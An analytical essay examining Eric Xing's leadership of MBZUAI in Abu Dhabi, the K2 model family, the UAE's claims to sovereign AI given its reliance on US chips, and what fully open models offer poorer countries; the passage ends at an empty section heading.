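# Eric Xing on the UAE's role in global AI research and sovereign AI

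## Eric Xing, MBZUAI and the case for a research centre in Abu Dhabi

Eric Xing is an American computer scientist and the president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded research university in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He argues that a small country can produce advanced AI and should own the models it relies on, and that publishing those models in full gives other countries a share in the technology.

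A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model does not keep the label for long. Sovereign AI means a country's ability to build, run and control AI systems without depending on foreign suppliers. The phrase can refer to data, models, chips or people, and a country may have one of these without the others.

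Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the data and training methods secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data or data recipe, code, logs and intermediate versions, so that others can study and reproduce it. Export controls here are the US rules that require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries. The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

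### From Carnegie Mellon to Abu Dhabi

Xing, a US citizen born in Shanghai, has doctorates in molecular biology and computer science, according to Rizvi's *Renowned professor to lead Abu Dhabi's pioneering artificial intelligence university*, published when MBZUAI hired him. He joined Carnegie Mellon in 2004. According to MBZUAI (2020), he also founded Petuum, a US company that makes software platforms for industrial AI and had raised over $120 million by the time he joined the university. He is also co-founder and chief scientist of a second company, GenBio AI, according to a World Economic Forum biography.

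The UAE had begun its AI programme before Xing arrived. In 2017 it appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026). The government founded MBZUAI by decree two years later. The university's interim president, the Oxford professor Michael Brady, said in Times Higher Education's *AI university president hopeful that Middle East can ‘catch up’* that it aimed to bring very good students to the UAE in the hope that they would stay to work and help the country move beyond oil.

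Accounts differ on whether Xing became president in 2020 or 2021. He accepted the post in 2020, MBZUAI announced it on 29 November, and he took office in January 2021, the same month the first students began their courses. He still holds the post and gave interviews as president in April and May 2026. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), he said he had kept his Carnegie Mellon chair and received US government research money through it, separately from his work in Abu Dhabi.

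### Xing's case for the place

In the same interview, Xing described a mission to create "a paradise for transformative research", a training ground for the best computer scientists and engineers, and a centre for start-ups in the Middle East and North Africa. He usually compares MBZUAI with Stanford. MBZUAI (2025) quoted him telling staff and students that Stanford is "the epicentre of everything", meaning its region's economy as well as its science. He hopes an "AI district" around MBZUAI will play the same role in the Gulf.

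Xing offered a better comparison for the design when he told Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, that MBZUAI was a hybrid, "Bell Labs plus a university". Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced much of modern computing and communications. A university on that pattern teaches and publishes, and also builds working systems at a scale that academics can rarely afford. MBZUAI's provost, Timothy Baldwin, told Diwakar (2025), in *The UAE’s University of AI is a pipeline for top tech talent*, a report for the news site Rest of World, that industry had come to dominate research on foundation models and that no other university was really competing.

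Xing argued in MBZUAI's *AI university maps course to the future* (2022) that Abu Dhabi suited such a centre because a new school in a young society starts "from a clean slate" and can change its ways quickly. He made a broader argument in The National's *From digital twins to frontier language models*, an interview from May 2026, saying that with AI, "success is no longer limited by the size of your land". In his view, a country is limited by how smart its people are and how strong its education system can become.

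He is right about land, but the argument leaves out money. Students at MBZUAI pay no fees and professors don't have to win grants, because the government pays. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Diwakar that talent "only matters when paired with compute". Compute, or computing power, also costs a great deal. A small country with excellent schools and no oil revenue would find MBZUAI hard to copy. The point about education is also more a hope than a description of the present, since Bloomberg (2025) reported that Emirati companies mostly hire their engineers from abroad. Xing would presumably reply that he came to solve this problem. He told Bloomberg that MBZUAI's job is to "train the people who can carry out the work".

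### How MBZUAI recruits

MBZUAI's offer to professors is mostly money and time. In Sifted's *How the ‘Stanford of the Middle East’ is attracting top European researchers* (2025), Xing said that MBZUAI pays salaries competitive even with industry, and recalled that a prestigious British post would have halved his American pay. Each professor also gets research money without writing proposals, up to a cap that rises with seniority. At other institutions, he said, "You write 20 proposals, you get one funded." Professors may also keep posts elsewhere, so they can join without leaving home for good.

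Students get full scholarships. MBZUAI also runs a month-long summer internship, which Baldwin described as a recruitment tool in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi AI university draws US students* (2025). About 2,000 people applied for 57 places in 2025, a quarter of participants came from US campuses, and most interns go on to apply for a graduate degree. Semafor also reported that the UAE government owns the intellectual property produced on campus, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to start a company. Xing had told Sifted that MBZUAI does not insist on keeping those rights when researchers start a company and decides case by case. Both accounts could be true if the state owns the work by default but negotiates exceptions, but Xing did not give Sifted the terms.

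Computing power also draws people to MBZUAI. The university owns advanced chips, which Xing says it bought legally and in compliance with US export controls. Alexander Pretko, a former Wall Street banker who came for a doctorate, told Diwakar that the resources and the quality of the faculty had persuaded him, and that similar backing was hard to find in the United States. Xing's own reputation probably helps recruit faculty, though nobody has measured how much. When MBZUAI appointed him, it credited him with more than 370 papers and 35,000 citations, and a senior researcher is more likely to take a call from a colleague of that standing than from a ministry.

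### Admissions, graduates and rankings

MBZUAI received more than 10,000 applications in 2026 and admitted a few hundred students, The National reported. It has been about this selective since its first intake, when it made offers to 101 of its 2,223 applicants, a little under 5 per cent. The Abu Dhabi Media Office put the 2025 rate at 5 per cent of more than 8,000 applicants. A low rate shows that many people want a fully funded place, but outsiders can learn little from it about the teaching.

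Xing says he does not want a very large university and would rather keep MBZUAI "elite, agile and highly concentrated", but it is growing fast. At the start of 2025 it had 365 students and 84 faculty. By August 2026, according to MBZUAI (2026), it had more than 900 students and 140 faculty. The student body has included undergraduates since 2025. Of the 24 faculty who had joined since January, 13 held residential posts and 11 were affiliated, adjunct or visiting, according to a separate announcement by MBZUAI (2026). Most of those 11 have their main jobs elsewhere, at institutions such as Heidelberg, Toronto and Johns Hopkins. If earlier hiring followed the same pattern, the number of professors who live and work in Abu Dhabi is well below 140.

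In May 2026 MBZUAI graduated its fifth cohort, of 140 postgraduates, and Xing said that around 80 per cent of graduates remain in the UAE. This figure bears most directly on Brady's original purpose, but it is weaker than it sounds. Middle East AI News, which reported the same percentage for 316 alumni in 2025, explained that it covers those who stayed for jobs, doctoral places or start-ups within twelve months of graduation. Someone who leaves the country after eighteen months therefore still counts as having stayed. So does a master's graduate who continues at MBZUAI, as more than 40 of the new doctoral students in August 2026 had done, a large number compared with a graduating class of 140. MBZUAI has also given a lower figure, 70 per cent, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of Bloomberg's 2025 profile.

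Soliman told Diwakar that the open question is whether the UAE can keep people who might otherwise treat the Gulf "as a stepping-stone" to the West. The first master's students graduated only in January 2023, so it is too early to know how many will stay for ten years. It is also too early to judge the companies. Xing expects the UAE to have firms comparable to Meta or OpenAI in five or ten years, while Baldwin counted ten start-ups in 2025 that alumni had founded since 2024.

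CSRankings, a public ranking of computer science departments that MBZUAI does not control, counts faculty papers at the most selective AI conferences and ignores reputation surveys, as the technology vendor Third Rock Techkno (2026) explains in a guide to UAE universities. MBZUAI ranked in the top 20 for its AI fields in 2023 and tenth in August 2026, across six fields that closely match its own departments. That is a remarkable rise for a university that opened in 2021, and it is the best evidence that Xing has built a serious research institution. But counting papers does not separate lasting work from work that merely passed review, and a wealthy university can climb the ranking by hiring professors who already publish a lot.

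Other outside evidence is mixed. According to MIT News, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has signed a five-year research agreement with MBZUAI, which it would be unlikely to do with a weak partner. But DW cited a 2026 report by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, in which the UAE's pool of AI engineers was not yet in the world's top tier.

### Recruitment during the 2026 war

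The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran replied with missile and drone strikes on the UAE, among other countries. The National (2026) reported in March that NYU Abu Dhabi had moved all classes online and was helping students and staff who wanted to leave. The same month, ICEF Monitor's *As Iran retaliates across the Middle East, schools close, students worry* (2026) found that the war was affecting demand for study in the region. By May, the government was considering tax and procedural incentives to bring back skilled foreigners who had left, according to The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026).

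Xing gave a calmer account of his own campus in Semafor's mid-April article *Life returning to normal at Abu Dhabi AI university, president says* (2026). He said there had been no direct hits nearby and that some students had left for a few weeks and then come back. People were anxious, he said, but daily work had not needed to change much.

The enrolment figures broadly support him. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *MBZUAI marks five years as rising global leader in AI research* that Xing counted over 650 students in early February. Subtracting the 140 who graduated in May and adding the 400 or more who arrived in August gives a little over 900, which matches MBZUAI's total. The numbers are rounded, but they make a large permanent departure of students unlikely. The intake was also about the same size as the year before.

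The faculty figures are less clear. Xing gave a total of 128 in February, and the net gain by August was 12, but MBZUAI counts 24 arrivals since January. Either half of the new faculty arrived in the first weeks of the year or some existing faculty left.

The 10,000 applications are limited evidence of MBZUAI's appeal since the war began. Admissions for autumn 2026 opened in September 2025, five months before the war, so many applicants will have applied before it started. The 80 per cent retention figure also predates the war. Applications for 2027, from people who know about the strikes, will be a much better test.

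### The Institute of Foundation Models

The "Bell Labs" half of the design is mainly the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the laboratory in which MBZUAI builds its large models, including the K2 family of language models. MBZUAI has announced its launch twice, first as a hub for generative AI in *Innovation accelerated* (MBZUAI, 2023), dated 17 October 2023, and again at an event in California on 22 May 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025). The university now dates IFM from the second launch, although it credited the earlier institute with a Hindi language model released in 2024. The 2025 launch added a laboratory in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, to the sites already announced in Paris and Abu Dhabi.

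The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) says its headquarters are in Abu Dhabi. Xing said that the California office gives access to people who understand "how to scale research into real-world applications". The office also lets IFM hire engineers who would never move to the Gulf. This is sensible recruitment, but it is slightly at odds with the idea that a country's success depends on its own education system.

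### Xing as a source

Much of what the public knows about MBZUAI comes from the university itself, from Xing, or from Abu Dhabi media reporting what they said. Xing says the university has "full autonomy", and he may well have a free hand in research. But the UAE government founded and pays for the university, and its chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, calls it a "national champion". Xing also has business interests in the field, since Petuum, the company he founded, worked with MBZUAI on the first K2 model. His reassurances about the war deserve particular care, because DW noted that the investigative group Bellingcat had found evidence suggesting that UAE authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the impact of Iranian drone strikes. His figures aren't wrong for these reasons, but an outside check, where one exists, should count for more than another interview.

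Three parts of his case are in dispute. Researchers disagree about how much the UAE's models depend on foreign technology and people. It is unclear how much a fully open model helps poorer and smaller countries that lack the computers and engineers to use it. Xing also presents MBZUAI as open to the whole world while describing the UAE to Goldman as a "strong island" of US alignment, raising the question of whether a state-funded university can be both open to the world and aligned with the US.

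## Does the UAE have sovereign AI? Xing's claim and the K2 models

In May 2026 Xing told The National that only the United States and China had been producing advanced AI a few years earlier, and that the UAE had now joined "the first league of AI producers". Discussing K2, he went further and said the UAE was "effectively the third country" able to build frontier models. It is fairly easy to show that the UAE produces advanced AI, but much harder to establish where it ranks in the world.

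Xing gave two reasons why a country should want its own models. The first is that people can use AI services without sending sensitive data abroad. The second is that the country's own institutions make the model. In his view, an Emirati model not only works in Arabic but is also "a sovereign model produced by Emirati institutions".

Under that generous definition, a model would count as sovereign even if an Emirati institution trained it on American chips, with foreign staff and text generated by Chinese models. It is more useful to consider the model, data, people and chips separately, because the UAE's position is quite different in each.

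### Jais and K2 Think

MBZUAI's early language models were mostly joint projects. In 2023 it worked with G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Cerebras, an American chip company, on Jais, a model for Arabic and English. MBZUAI (2026) credits IFM engineers with contributing to Jais and to a similar model for Kazakh. The first K2 came out in 2024, according to Middle East AI News, and had 65 billion parameters. Parameters are, in effect, a model's weights, and developers use their number to describe its size.

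K2 Think followed in September 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. MBZUAI (2025) announced it jointly with G42 and said the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times larger.

The K2 Think team built it on Qwen2.5-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and published. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Xing co-wrote, explains that the team chose this model because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so they could test their own methods properly.

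The researchers first trained Qwen further on an existing public collection of worked solutions, which took it to about 79 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition for school students. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check. That added only about 5 per cent. When they skipped the worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen, it added nearly 40 per cent, but the final result was worse. So IFM's contribution in 2025 was a method for improving somebody else's model, which is respectable research but doesn't amount to sovereignty over the model.

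The test results were also in dispute. Researchers at ETH Zurich argued the same month that some of the test problems had appeared in K2 Think's training data, that K2 Think had received outside help its rivals had not, and that the comparison understated some rivals' scores.

Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure, so the objection about outside help is easy to check. A separate model writes a plan for each question, K2 Think produces three answers, and another separate model picks the best one. This is a reasonable way to build a product but a poor basis for comparison with a single model answering once. The headline score also weighted four maths tests by their number of questions, so the longest test counted most.

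MBZUAI announced the next version in *K2 Think V2* (2026) and said it had removed the test problems from the new training data, but it did not mention the critique. The removal addresses the complaint about overlap for the later model. It does not correct the 2025 figures, and the claim about models 20 times larger should carry little weight.

### K2-V2 and the "fully sovereign" model

IFM stopped depending on Alibaba's weights in December 2025, when it released K2-V2. According to the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025), IFM trained this 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team assembled most of the text itself from public sources. It also designed its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to handle English and Arabic efficiently. This was the most important step in the K2 line for the model layer, and from this point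 the UAE's claim to have made its own large model is sound.

But foreign models played a large part in producing the training data. The team used a small model from the French company Mistral to write questions and answers totalling roughly 950 billion words. For a later stage of training, it collected more than 250 million maths problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write the solutions. It also added solutions from DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model.

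Before the later stage, K2-V2 solved none of the problems on the 2025 AIME. By the third of that stage's four steps it solved 53 per cent, an improvement the K2 Team credits to the reasoning data. So K2-V2 learned much of its mathematical reasoning by imitating Chinese and American models. Many developers do the same, and K2-V2 does not need those models to run, but IFM would have had a harder time if Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI had not published them.

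Xing is also wise not to base his definition of sovereign AI on Arabic. On an Arabic test of general knowledge, K2-V2 scored 65.5 before its final tuning, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a similarly sized model, scored 74.1, so an Emirati ministry that only wanted good Arabic might well have chosen the Chinese model.

In January 2026 IFM rebuilt K2 Think on top of K2-V2. In a joint announcement with G42 and Cerebras, MBZUAI (2026) presented this as a milestone for the country's "technological sovereignty". It described the model as "100% sovereign" and said that it used "only IFM-curated data". Curating data means choosing and filtering it, which is different from producing it, and the science questions that IFM added for this version came from a dataset by Nvidia, the American chip company. The new version was still more sovereign than the 2025 one, which was built on Alibaba's model, because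 IFM developed the base model and did the reasoning training itself.

### K2 Horizon and the frontier

MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, on 3 September 2026. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch, and the others have 3.7, 7, 32, 36 and 375 billion. The largest is meant for demanding business use. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each token. It uses 23 billion parameters per token, so it costs much less to run than its full size suggests.

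IFM also reported a new technique that generates blocks of tokens in parallel instead of one at a time, which makes the models about three times faster, and a new routing system that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model. The weights were available immediately, but the model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, listed the data and training code as still to come.

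Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That is 30 more than its predecessor scored, a very large improvement for one release. But the timing is awkward for Xing's claim, because he called the UAE the third frontier country four months before K2 Horizon came out, when the model he could point to scored about 17.

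Even with a score of 47, K2 Horizon was short of the frontier, at least 15 points behind the top three models. The day before its launch, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 62, and two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, ranked above Muse Spark.

IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, a version of the model card, compares the largest model with several others, including GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and GPT 5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI. IFM took the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could and ran the remaining tests itself.

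| Test (per cent) | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a computer terminal) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| tau3-Banking (using software tools) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |

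K2 Horizon does well at using tools and carrying out tasks, with half as many parameters as GLM 5.2. It is much weaker in difficult science, scoring less than half as much as either rival on CritPt. GLM 5.2 is also free to download, so K2 Horizon is not clearly the best model even among those anyone can download. The card leaves out Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which would have made the gap look wider.

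Xing must have meant "third country" in terms of quality, because Mistral in France and LG in South Korea had both trained their own large models well before May 2026. The UAE could be third in quality, but he gave The National no comparison to support this, and IFM did not include Mistral's or LG's models on its card. K2 Horizon makes his case stronger than it was in May. On present evidence, the UAE is one of a small group of countries that can build strong models, though these are some distance behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

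### Does the data stay at home?

Xing's argument about data is correct but incomplete. If a hospital in Abu Dhabi runs K2 on computers in Abu Dhabi, its patients' records don't have to leave the country. But the same would be true if it ran GLM 5.2 or Qwen on those computers, since anyone can download them. So keeping data in the country isn't, on its own, a reason to spend public money on training models.

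Using an Emirati model does not guarantee sovereignty either. MBZUAI also offers K2 Horizon as an online service through partners including Cerebras, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands. A customer who uses one of these services may be sending data abroad to an Emirati model, which is roughly the situation Xing wants to avoid.

There is a better argument than "data remains here" for building the model as well as hosting it. The K2 Team points out that anyone who wants to train a model further, for instance on medical or legal text, benefits from knowing what went into it. Further training can damage a model's existing abilities, and the usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training data. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data. A country with its own model also doesn't have to worry that Alibaba will stop publishing,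 or wonder what the developer trained the model to say about politics.

### Who builds the models

MBZUAI says that dividing IFM between Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris "places frontier model development in the UAE" while drawing on talent elsewhere. It did not say at the launch how many people work in each office. Knowing the headcounts would settle much of the argument about the people layer.

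The California office seems important. Its director, Hector Liu, spoke for the K2 Horizon launch alongside Xing, and both are contacts for the K2-V2 paper. If the engineers who know how to train these models live mainly in California, the UAE might struggle to make the next model without them, even though it owns the existing ones. American companies could hire those engineers away, and the US government could in principle restrict what they do for a foreign employer.

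Under Xing's definition, none of this counts against K2, because the institution is Emirati wherever its staff live. That definition seems too lenient, although American AI laboratories also employ many foreigners and their models are still considered American. The difference is that most of those employees live in the United States, where they train the next group of engineers. MBZUAI's graduates are supposed to do the same for Abu Dhabi, if enough of them stay.

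### Chips and American permission

The UAE depends most heavily on other countries for chips. The K2 Team trained K2-V2 on Nvidia's H200 chips. Cheng and colleagues ran K2 Think on Cerebras's unusually large processor, where it generated about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times what they considered typical of an ordinary cloud provider. For the biggest K2 Horizon model, IFM recommends a server with eight H200s. Nvidia and Cerebras are American, so the US government can limit how many of these chips reach Abu Dhabi.

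The US government has recently become more willing to allow these exports. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries under its export rules. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The department's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), also mentions the UAE's commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

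Most countries outside the restricted groups can now receive advanced chips without a licence. The US Commerce Department kept the requirement for the UAE, and the new rule only makes exceptions to it, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The exceptions cover the UAE government, eight American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, and two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Anyone else in the country can ask for approval, and the US Commerce Secretary decides.

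MBZUAI is not on the list. It may qualify as part of the government, but it is unclear under the rule whether a state-funded university is a government agency. If MBZUAI doesn't qualify, IFM would need its own licence or approval to buy more advanced chips, or would have to rent computing power from a company that has them.

Under the rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The UAE's most important AI company can therefore keep its easy access to chips by ceasing, in some legal sense, to be Emirati, which is a clear sign that the country does not control this layer.

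### Can a country that imports its chips be sovereign?

A sceptic would say that sovereignty depends on access to chips. A model goes out of date within months, and a country that needs permission to train the next one is sovereign only while that permission lasts. The best evidence for this is in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes how the Biden administration hoped to gain influence by offering American computing power with conditions attached, and concludes that this had worked so far. Under American pressure, G42 reportedly sold its investments in Chinese technology companies and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. A G42 representative valued the scrapped Chinese hardware at between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, an amount that suggests the company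 didn't feel free to keep it.

The pressure runs both ways. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that Washington significantly relaxed its controls in July and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. If they are right, the UAE has become fairly good at bargaining over its dependence on the United States.

The sceptic's standard also excludes nearly every country. France and South Korea train their models largely on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia relies on a Taiwanese company to manufacture them. If sovereignty means making everything at home, no country has it and the word isn't much use. Xing's position is more modest than his slogans. At the K2 Horizon launch, MBZUAI quoted him as saying that progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API", a connection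 to a model that another company runs. A foreign supplier can quickly switch off an API, but it can't take back a model that is already on a computer in Abu Dhabi.

This reply is convincing about the models the UAE already has, but less so about future ones. If Washington stopped approving chip exports, Emirati hospitals and ministries could keep running K2 Horizon for years on their own machines, and IFM could probably train another model or two on its existing chips. But K2 gained 30 points in a single release and its American and Chinese rivals are also improving quickly, so a laboratory that could not buy new chips would soon fall far behind.

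## What open models give smaller nations and the Global South

Most countries can't afford a laboratory like IFM, let alone the chips it runs on. Xing offers them published models. If the UAE releases its models in full, other countries can use and study them without paying to build their own.

### Xing's argument for openness

When a country can reach AI only through a foreign company's API, its engineers can query the model but can't inspect it, change it or learn from it how to build one. Xing told Goldman that without open source "fewer people would be able to build with" these technologies, or even understand them. At the K2 Horizon launch, MBZUAI quoted him as saying that AI "should be built with the world, not kept from it".

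He also told Goldman that open source "applies pressure on closed systems". The usual argument is that a company can't charge much for a model when a free one is nearly as good, and 24/7 Wall St. read the K2 Horizon release that way. That argument holds for open models in general but is less convincing for K2 Horizon, because GLM 5.2 was already free and did better on most of the tests IFM published. K2 Horizon could add more pressure on disclosure than on price, by giving users a reason to ask other developers for their training data.

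The UAE benefits as well. Goldman reported that Xing treats openness as a strategic choice that builds the country's credibility as a hub for responsible AI. If anything, this makes the offer more believable, because a country that wants influence has a reason to keep publishing, though it might stop if the influence never came.

Xing wants developers to release more than weights. In Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), he said the aim was to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like". An engineer in Nairobi can run and adapt a model with only its weights. If developers also release the data, code and checkpoints (copies saved during training), a research group there can find out when an ability appeared and try to reproduce it. This is closer to open science, and a country could learn from it how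 to build its own models, but only if it already has such a research group.

### The Global South workshop

Xing did not mention the Global South by name in his launch statement or in the remarks Goldman quoted. MBZUAI's work on the Global South comes mainly from Monojit Choudhury, a professor of natural language processing there. According to MBZUAI (2026), he and Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research India led a three-day workshop in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, co-organised by the Abu Dhabi campus of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and sponsored by Microsoft. More than 40 academics, company researchers and NGO staff proposed research questions, refined them in groups and voted for a final twelve. Choudhury presented the result, MBZUAI's *AI for the Global South* (2026), in New Delhi two months later.

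Of the 44 contributors the report lists, 14 worked at MBZUAI and three listed African universities as their affiliations. The report's agenda was therefore set by experts, and the people it concerns might have chosen differently. Fajri Koto, one of the organisers, seems aware of this. In MBZUAI's *Balancing the future of AI* (2025), he described a national survey on what Indonesians, who speak more than 700 languages, want from language technology and whether they need chatbots at all.

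The report finds gaps in money, data, language and institutions. Frontier models cost so much that few can build them, and the products that reach poorer countries often don't suit them well. Workers in the Global South label data for low pay, and foreign companies sell the resulting models back to their communities. Many governments lack officials who can oversee complex AI systems. We also know little about whether AI helps in these countries, because most studies of its effects come from the United States and Europe.

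The report suggests that governments build these concerns into national AI strategies and purchasing standards. It urges funders to pay for shared datasets, evaluation tools, training programmes and regional research networks, which could pool computing power. A fully open model would supply some of the data and tools, but not the training programmes or research networks.

### What IFM has released

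MBZUAI announced on 3 September that every K2 Horizon model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. Xing told Reuters that the release also included intermediate checkpoints. IFM's model cards were less definite. *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* describes the data, recipe and code of the 7-billion-parameter model as already public. For both the flagship and *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, IFM wrote that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* offered a version of the 32-billion-parameter model from the first stage of final training, with the last checkpoint still to come.

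In the German review *K2 Horizon*, Cornelißen (2026) tested the dataset links the day after the launch. Two datasets linked from the model cards were inaccessible, and neither was among IFM's 17 public datasets. IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, one of five further datasets in the K2 Horizon series, had a public description but no data files that the hosting site could detect. At least one of the other four did contain readable text. Cornelißen's conclusion that the announcement was premature rather than fraudulent seems fair. He also noted that IFM itself had promised training data "or" data recipes, a weaker commitment than the one in MBZUAI's press release.

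IFM now says it has delivered. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026), its technical report of 16 November, lists the pre-training data, the training logs, all the code and checkpoints from every stage of training as available. It also lists the software pipelines that produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and developers rarely publish such pipelines. The list is the laboratory's own claim, and Cornelißen's check predates it by ten weeks, so anyone who needs the data should download it before planning around it. If the release is complete, it is valuable to researchers with little money. Four of the models share the same training text and recipe, so a university could study the effect of model size without training a large model itself.

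### What the models cost to run

IFM recommends eight H200 chips for the flagship, which needs them mainly for their memory. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the server has to hold all 375 billion. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 750 gigabytes (GB), not counting working space. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks models for local use, put the requirement at about 848 GB for a new version with an add-on for speed (*「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル*, 2026).

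The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the other five:

| Parameters | Memory for the weights alone | Where MBZUAI expects it to run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | about 2 GB | watches and glasses |
| 3.7 billion | about 7 GB | phones |
| 7 billion | about 14 GB | phones |
| 32 billion | about 64 GB | laptops and local servers |
| 36 billion | about 72 GB | local servers |
| 375 billion | about 750 GB | large organisations' servers |

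Fourteen gigabytes is too much for most phones. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. But the version of the 7-billion-parameter model that IFM prepared for ordinary computers was uncompressed, and it needed a modified copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. A phone may well be able to run this model, but a rural clinic could not simply have installed it in September.

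Small models also make up for their size by reasoning at length. IFM advises users of the 7-billion-parameter model to allow at least 32,768 tokens for each reply. On a cheap device that produces ten tokens a second, a reply that used the whole allowance would take about 55 minutes. Users can choose a lower reasoning setting, but IFM warns that this reduces accuracy.

The 36-billion-parameter model may be the most useful of the six for a poorer country. According to the technical report, it nearly matches a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data while using one-seventh as many parameters per token, so it needs much less computation for each answer. A university or hospital could run it on one good server. Without one, it would again have to be a customer of an online service.

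### Which languages the models support

Cornelißen found that the model cards listed only English, plus Chinese for the smallest model. Leaving out Arabic is odd for an Emirati flagship, especially since IFM had designed K2-V2's tokenizer with Arabic in mind. Models can often handle languages that their developers don't list, but, as Cornelißen pointed out about German, nobody is vouching for the result.

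MBZUAI has separate models for some neglected languages: Jais for Arabic, Nanda for Hindi and Sherkala for Kazakh. This is useful work, though three languages is a small start. According to the workshop report, counting languages is also a doubtful measure, because developers tend to support the standard written form, while many people rely on speech or on a dialect the model has hardly seen. A model that officially supports a language can therefore still be useless to a farmer who speaks it.

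Open models offer a way round this because people elsewhere can add what IFM left out. A Saudi company, Humain, took this approach with a Chinese model. On the day K2 Horizon came out, Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced an Arabic model made by training MiniMax-M3 on more than a trillion further tokens of Arabic text. Liu (2026) reported this in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* for Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper that covered the news favourably.

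The case supports Xing on adaptation but weakens his claim for full openness, since Humain built on a model that IFM classes as only open-weight in its own card. K2 Horizon was not yet available when Humain did the work, so Humain was not rejecting it. Saudi Arabia is also not a poor country, and training on a trillion tokens takes many chips. For most of the world's languages, nobody has collected nearly that much text.

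### Who uses them

Early demand was small. Cornelißen counted between 151 and 220 downloads of each K2 Horizon model on the day after release, which is too soon to mean much. A slightly better guide is an undated count on the download page for the previous generation, *K2-V2*, which showed 357 downloads of the base model, about 5,300 of the version tuned for conversation, and 55,000 of TxT360, a training dataset listed with them. TxT360 had been online longer, and automated systems can inflate such figures. Even so, many people seem to want the data more than the model, which fits Xing's view that developers should publish data as well as weights.

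Download counts don't show where the users live. MBZUAI's launch announcement named no ministry, hospital or business in a lower-income country that planned to use K2 Horizon. Xing's claim that openness widens access is reasonable in principle. The Apache 2.0 licence on the models and code removes one obstacle by permitting commercial use. To show that openness widens access in practice, MBZUAI would need to identify users in lower-income countries and explain what they did with the models.

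### Computing power, people and misuse

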